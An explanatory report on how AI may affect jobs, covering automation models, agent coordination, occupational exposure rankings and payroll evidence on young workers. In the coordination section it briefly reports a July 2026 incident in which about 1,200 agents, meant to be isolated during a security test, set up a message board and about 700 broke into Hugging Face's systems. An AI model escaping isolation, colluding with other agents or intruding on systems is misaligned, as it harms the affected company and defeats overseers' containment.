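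Restrepo describes two extreme paths to this economy, which differ in the order that jobs are automated. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks of a worker's job that need the least compute, and wages change gradually. If compute is plentiful and the constraint is knowing how to automate, each task is automated as soon as somebody finds a method. On this second path, people whose tasks nobody can automate yet may become very well paid, because their work is the bottleneck, and then take a sudden pay cut when somebody finds a method for their last task.

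### Whether AI agents can work together

The pace of change in Restrepo's model depends on algorithms and compute. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) add in *Organizing Intelligence* that AI agents must also be able to work together. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded. They distinguish competence, or skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, the ability to work well with others.

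In the paper's main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while a writer has the opposite scores. Because the skills substitute poorly for each other, the paper combines the scores with the harmonic mean, 2/(1/coding + 1/writing), which gives either person 1.8. Even unlimited coding skill would raise the coder's combined score only to 2. But a team of equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so it scores 5. An AI that scores 3 at both would be more competent than either person but less competent than the team.

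Coordination determines how big a firm can usefully get. In the example, the best number of workers is 1.75/(1 − k) − 1, where k is the firm's average coordination score. This is 6 when k is 0.75, about 17 when k is 0.9 and 174 when k is 0.99. When k is 1 or more, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so there is no best size. A firm of AI agents that coordinate this well could take over a large market.

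Pay changes well before that point. AI that roughly matches the average person working alone cuts specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1, but all 14 people keep their jobs. If the AI becomes better than everybody at both tasks but no better at coordinating, specialists earn 0.39, less than the 0.48 earned by the human coordinators who manage AI. Once the AI is also better than everybody at coordinating, the human coordinators lose their jobs but the specialists keep theirs. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment.

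Jobs can also disappear gradually or suddenly, depending on whether people and AI work in the same firm. In one version of the example they do, and the number of specialists falls steadily from 4.58 to zero as the AI's skill rises from 3 to about 3.3 (the model allows fractions of a worker). In another, people work in separate human firms. When the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, firms run entirely by AI become cheaper, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once.

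Imas and colleagues chose the formulas behind these numbers for illustration, and they describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts. Nobody has measured a real AI system's coordination on this scale. As evidence that it is still low, they cite a 2025 study in which groups of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. They also describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a security test, set up a message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident is odd evidence for poor coordination, because the agents cooperated in large numbers without anyone organising them, even if no employer would want what they did.

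If Imas and colleagues are right, tests of a single AI agent are a poor guide to when jobs will disappear, and a modest improvement in teamwork could matter more than a large one in coding. Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. The two views are compatible if sudden losses happen in one industry at a time, after AI firms have had time to set up and win customers.

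### Why unimportant work may outlast difficult work

Restrepo's model shows how an easier job could outlast a harder one. He calls it an "intriguing possibility" that machines may never take over much of today's work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reports this more strongly, as a prediction that most human work will survive because it isn't worth automating.

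Suppose it takes 1,000 units of compute to replace an hour of a fusion engineer's work and 200 to replace an hour of a hotel porter's, including the cost of running a robot. At ten cents a unit, the machine costs $100 an hour for the engineer's work and $20 for the porter's. Energy companies are short of engineers and pay them $300 an hour, so they automate the work as soon as anybody knows how. Hotels can find plenty of porters at $15 an hour and have no reason to replace them. The engineer's work is therefore automated first, even though it takes five times as much compute.

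Being inessential to economic growth doesn't protect a job that is cheap to automate. Restrepo lists customer support as supplementary work, and Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do nearly all the tasks of a customer service representative who works online. Proofreading is also inessential, and OpenAI puts it in the high-risk group. The inessential jobs most likely to last are low-paid ones that would take a lot of computing power or an expensive robot to automate.

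Even the porter's job is safe only while compute is worth more in other uses. If new data centres lowered the value of a unit of compute to five cents, replacing the porter would cost $10 an hour, and the porter would have to accept less than that to keep the job.

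## What has happened to employment so far

There is little sign so far that the occupations ranked most exposed to AI have shrunk relative to the others. They should have by now if the rankings also gave the order in which occupations lose jobs. Among people in their early twenties, however, there is a large gap between the most exposed occupations and the others, and economists disagree about how much of it is due to AI.

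### Two rankings and five years of job figures

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) checked two rankings of occupations, Frey and Osborne's and one from Microsoft, against what happened to American jobs between 2019 and 2024. Microsoft researchers studied 200,000 conversations that Americans had with the company's Copilot assistant in 2024. They gave an occupation a high "AI applicability" score if people successfully used Copilot for a large share of its work, and listed the 40 highest-scoring and 40 lowest-scoring occupations. Broady and colleagues used O*NET's occupation codes to match 70 of these 80 to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and to government figures on jobs and pay.

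Employment rose by 4%, to 8.62 million, in occupations with high AI applicability and fell by about 1% in those with low applicability, which are mostly manual. This is the opposite of what one would expect if AI had been removing jobs, but the pandemic explains much of it. Manual jobs fell by 9.5% in 2020 alone, compared with 4.2% for the others. The result therefore depends on the starting year. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and between the 2022 and 2024 figures, low-applicability jobs grew by almost 6% and high-applicability jobs by only about 2%.

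Frey and Osborne's ranking did a little better:

| Risk of automation | Occupations | Occupations that lost jobs | Average change in employment | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | 21 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | 11 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | 8 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk occupations grew and the others shrank, as the ranking would suggest. The moderate group did worse than the high-risk group because of one small high-risk occupation. The number of fashion models rose by 131%, and the averages weight every occupation equally, however few people work in it. Without fashion models, the high-risk group also shrank by about 6%.

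Employment changes in individual occupations varied far more than the averages. Employment fell by 51% among telemarketers, who score high on both rankings. It also fell by 34% among dredge operators, although Copilot can do almost nothing for them. Employment of market research analysts grew by 27%, although they also score fairly high on both rankings.

These figures are a weak test of either ranking. They stop in 2024, when AI systems could do much less than they can now. The 70 occupations come from the two extremes of Microsoft's list, so the tables include no software developers. The low-risk group consists largely of academics, writers and a few medical specialists, who differ from roofers and telephone operators in many ways besides their risk of automation. Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused any of the changes.

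### Young workers in exposed jobs

Figures for a whole occupation can hide a change that affects only some of its workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for such changes in monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. The records cover millions of workers and include their ages and job titles. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, mainly using the index by Eloundou and colleagues.

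One study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed occupations by September 2025. Older workers showed no such fall. The 16% excludes changes that affect all of a firm's jobs equally. For example, it would not include a bank cutting all its jobs by a tenth, but it would include the bank cutting its young programmers by more than its young security guards.

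In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a new version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data up to June. They now emphasise a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. The same measure gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025, so the gap has grown by four percentage points in less than a year. The earlier 16% figure used a different method and isn't comparable.

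About half of the 19% shortfall is growth that did not happen, so it does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. The measure can also count one person twice. Suppose exposed and less exposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and five who would have become programmers become nursing aides instead. The exposed jobs now employ 95 and the less exposed jobs 105, a shortfall of almost 10%, though as many young people have jobs as before. Some young people probably did switch in this way, but not enough to make up for the loss, because total employment in this age group fell by about 2%.

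Few of the missing workers seem to have been laid off. After 2022, the rate at which young people left exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. The difference came from hiring, as employers mostly kept their young staff but took on fewer new ones. California may be an exception, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite some evidence of more layoffs there among graduates in exposed jobs.

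Changes in employment also varied with the type of AI use. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both kinds of use at once. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more. The difference was about 4% for 26- to 30-year-olds and close to zero for workers over 50. More collaborative use was not associated with a fall in employment for young workers, and it was associated with growth of about 2% for those aged 41 to 49.

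Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence about how AI affects employment. High interest rates, for example, would probably not reduce hiring only where people delegate to Claude. But the classification is based on what Claude's users do, so a customer who asks Claude to write a complaint would count as handing over a writing task, even though no employer has changed how it works.

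Pay has hardly changed in response to AI. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, although Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. Firms may find it easier to leave a post empty than to offer less pay for it. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

### Other explanations for the gap

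The best-known objection is that much of the fall came too soon after ChatGPT's release for AI to have caused it. According to the Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American think tank, almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Employers would have had to decide within about six months of the release that ChatGPT could replace junior staff, and then reorganise the work. A few firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, which is quicker than reorganising, but this is unlikely to explain so much of the fall. The objection is weaker for the years since, when AI became much more capable and the gap kept growing.

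Something else must therefore have caused at least part of the early fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several possible causes by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, in firms that had been in the data since 2018.

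| What the comparison allows for | Gap by June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| How much of the work people do from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

**Interest rates** began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and firms often hire less when borrowing costs more. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and allowing for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may therefore miss the effect on a software company that depended on cheap funding.

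**Earlier overhiring** could also explain a fall, if firms hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then cut back. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30, which is 17 more than a return to normal would require. They were also back to their earlier position by November 2022, so a simple correction should have ended then. Excluding technology firms or computing jobs barely changes the results. However, the most exposed occupations were already falling relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT was released, so the decline may have continued without it.

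**Remote work** may make firms less willing to hire beginners, who learn partly by sitting next to experienced colleagues. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker when they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with the payroll records, and the link remained. They also found it in jobs that people can't do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists. The two groups probably disagree because they used different data, and neither has shown that its data are better for this question.

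**Education** is the most serious problem. Allowing for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap. In a second sample, which includes firms that joined the data later, it reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The pandemic disrupted the education of people who are now in their early twenties, so employers may have become less keen to hire new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI.

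Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects jobs. Degrees mostly teach knowledge that people have written down, which is also what language models learn best. If so, controlling for education removes some of the effect they want to measure. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. They also found a clear gap among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, and trouble in the graduate job market would not explain that gap.

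A general slowdown in hiring would hurt young people most, because they are looking for their first jobs. Hiring and departures have both fallen across the American economy since 2022. The slowdown might affect exposed jobs more because they often require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern among 18- to 21-year-olds.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the payroll records but by only about 2 in a large government survey. The survey estimate was not clearly different from zero. The two sources match closely for professional services, information and finance, and differ most for education, health and public administration. ADP's customers in the study are larger than typical American firms, and young people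 may have found work at small, new firms instead. The 19% is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole.

*Research on AI and the labor market*, a review from the American think tank Brookings, calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim harm to particular groups of workers. That is a fair judgement about causes, but the gap itself is well established in one large set of firms, and its growth since 2025 makes a temporary cause less likely.

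### Why juniors may be affected before seniors

Juniors and seniors with the same job title often do different tasks. Suppose a firm has ten financial analysts. The six juniors spend 90% of their time on calculations and first drafts, while the four seniors spend 25% of their time on those tasks and the rest with clients. If AI halves the time these tasks take and the amount of work stays the same, the firm needs 45% fewer hours from juniors and 12.5% fewer from seniors. An exposure ranking would show only that 64% of the occupation's work is exposed.

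The firm can make this change without dismissing anybody. If juniors usually stay for two years before leaving or being promoted, it hires three a year. If it hires nobody for one year, it goes from six juniors to three. Seniors leave more slowly, so a firm that avoided layoffs would reduce their numbers later, even if AI could do their work equally well.

Senior workers also have more tacit knowledge. In the payroll data, employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on it, even after Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for education. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on written-down knowledge, but the researchers could not separate this from the effect of education.

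AI could raise or lower how much beginners need to know to get hired, depending on how firms use it. In the model from *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), firms that automate junior work hire fewer beginners and expect them to know more, because beginners then have to catch the machine's mistakes. Firms that use AI to help beginners instead can hire people who know less.

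Junior jobs can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. In the Chicago Fed figures, the number of roofers' helpers fell by 42% between 2019 and 2024 while the number of roofers rose by 5%, although language models can do almost none of either job.

### Whether automation moves up the career path

AI that starts with junior work may move on to senior work. Whether a beginner can catch up with it depends on how fast each improves. Suppose AI can now do the work of someone with two years' experience, and improves by the equivalent of six months' experience each year. A beginner, who gains a full year of experience each year, would catch up after four years. If AI improves by a full year or more each year, the beginner never catches up. An employer who expects this has little reason to train beginners, even if today's senior workers are still much better than AI.

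The evidence on cognitive and social work suggests that machines gain skills in a different order from people. The example instead treats experience as a single scale, with the same order for both. A model can draft a report as well as an experienced analyst and still be unable to keep a difficult client. Automation may therefore replace most of the work at one stage of a career, none at the next and some at the stage after that.

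If machines don't become able to do senior work, firms may run short of people who can. For example, a profession that needs 2,000 seniors, each of whom works at that level for 20 years, has to promote 100 people a year. If one junior in four becomes a senior, its firms must hire a total of 400 juniors a year. If they hire only 100, they will promote 25 a year, and after 20 years the profession will have 500 seniors. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because competitors can hire away the people it trains.

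The gap in the payroll data would spread to workers in their late twenties to some extent even if AI never learned any senior work, because a 24-year-old whom nobody hired in 2023 would be 27 in 2026 and missing from the older group instead. To tell whether AI was also taking over more senior work, researchers would have to check whether firms had cut back on hiring people who already had several years' experience.

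### Furman's two jobs

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) compares two jobs he held at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president on the economy and publishes reports. He was a junior staff member there during the Clinton administration and chaired the council from 2013 to early 2017.

As a junior, Furman tracked economic data, wrote short memos, drafted reports and helped with forecasts and speeches. He thinks AI directed by senior people could now easily do 95% of that job. The other 5% was looking after his boss on trips, which once meant finding a new tie after a spill. As chair, he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to other economists, and he doesn't think AI could do that. He believes about ten people with AI could now do most of the work the council's staff of about 35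 did then.

In Furman's account, seniority doesn't protect a job. The council also employs experienced economists, many of them professors on leave, who mostly analyse data and write on a computer. He thinks AI threatens them more than it threatens most junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body that hires similar people, because those juniors spend much of their time running meetings and building support for policies. An exposure ranking would probably treat junior staff at the two bodies as the same occupation.

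Furman knows the work very well, but he based his claim on judgement rather than a trial, and many of his former colleagues disagreed. Epoch AI ran trials on similar research and writing, and none of the models it tested met the standard it sets for employees. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Furman's plan keeps ten people to direct the work and challenge its conclusions. But ten might not be enough if they had to redo as much of the models' work as Epoch would have had to.

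He also counts only what the council used to produce. If analysis became much cheaper, the White House might ask for more of it, and a staff of 35 could do more than a staff of ten. A council without junior staff would save money on memos, but it would also stop training people who might later run it, and that loss would not appear for years. Furman credits his first job, and the mentors he had there, with making him who he is today.

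### Whether a machine took the job

Payroll records show whom a firm paid but not what work its machines did, so they can't establish on their own that AI replaced a worker. A researcher would also need to know that the firm used AI for that worker's tasks and that it would otherwise have employed a person to do them. The second condition is especially hard to show when the main change is reduced hiring, because nobody can identify the person who would have got the job.

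ADP removes firms' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check which ones used AI and compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most and fell least where people use it least, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But the states with the most Claude use may also have more of the firms that overhired during the pandemic or that let staff work from home.

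Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be better, though still not conclusive. A firm may adopt AI because it is growing and can't find enough staff, or because it is in trouble and needs to cut costs, and in either case its employment would have changed anyway. The most convincing evidence would come from a large company that introduced AI in randomly chosen offices and recorded how many people each office hired over the next few years.

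It is hard to tell from companies' own explanations whether AI is replacing workers. Broady and colleagues describe Meta's plan in May 2026 to cut a tenth of its staff while reorganising around AI, and layoffs at Oracle as it spent more on data centres. A company can cut jobs to pay for AI even if AI can't do the work of the people who leave. The consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which counts announced layoffs, suggested that technology companies were doing this. American employers announced about 301,000 job cuts in the first four months of 2026, half as many as in the same months of 2025.

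### Overall employment in 2026

Total employment shows no sign of mass replacement of workers. In the firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow, employment grew by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. These firms all survived the whole period, so they probably grew faster than the average employer, but the difference between the two growth rates is small.

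Large changes in young workers' employment barely affect these totals. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the sample, and 57% of that age group were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, that shortfall would equal only about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

The effect is easier to see among recent university graduates. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The institute attributes the rise partly to AI, though less confidently than headlines about a "jobs apocalypse" do.

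The payroll figures end in June 2026, three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they don't cover employers' response to the newest models. The response to older models may also be incomplete, since a firm that leaves posts empty instead of dismissing people shrinks only as fast as its staff leave.
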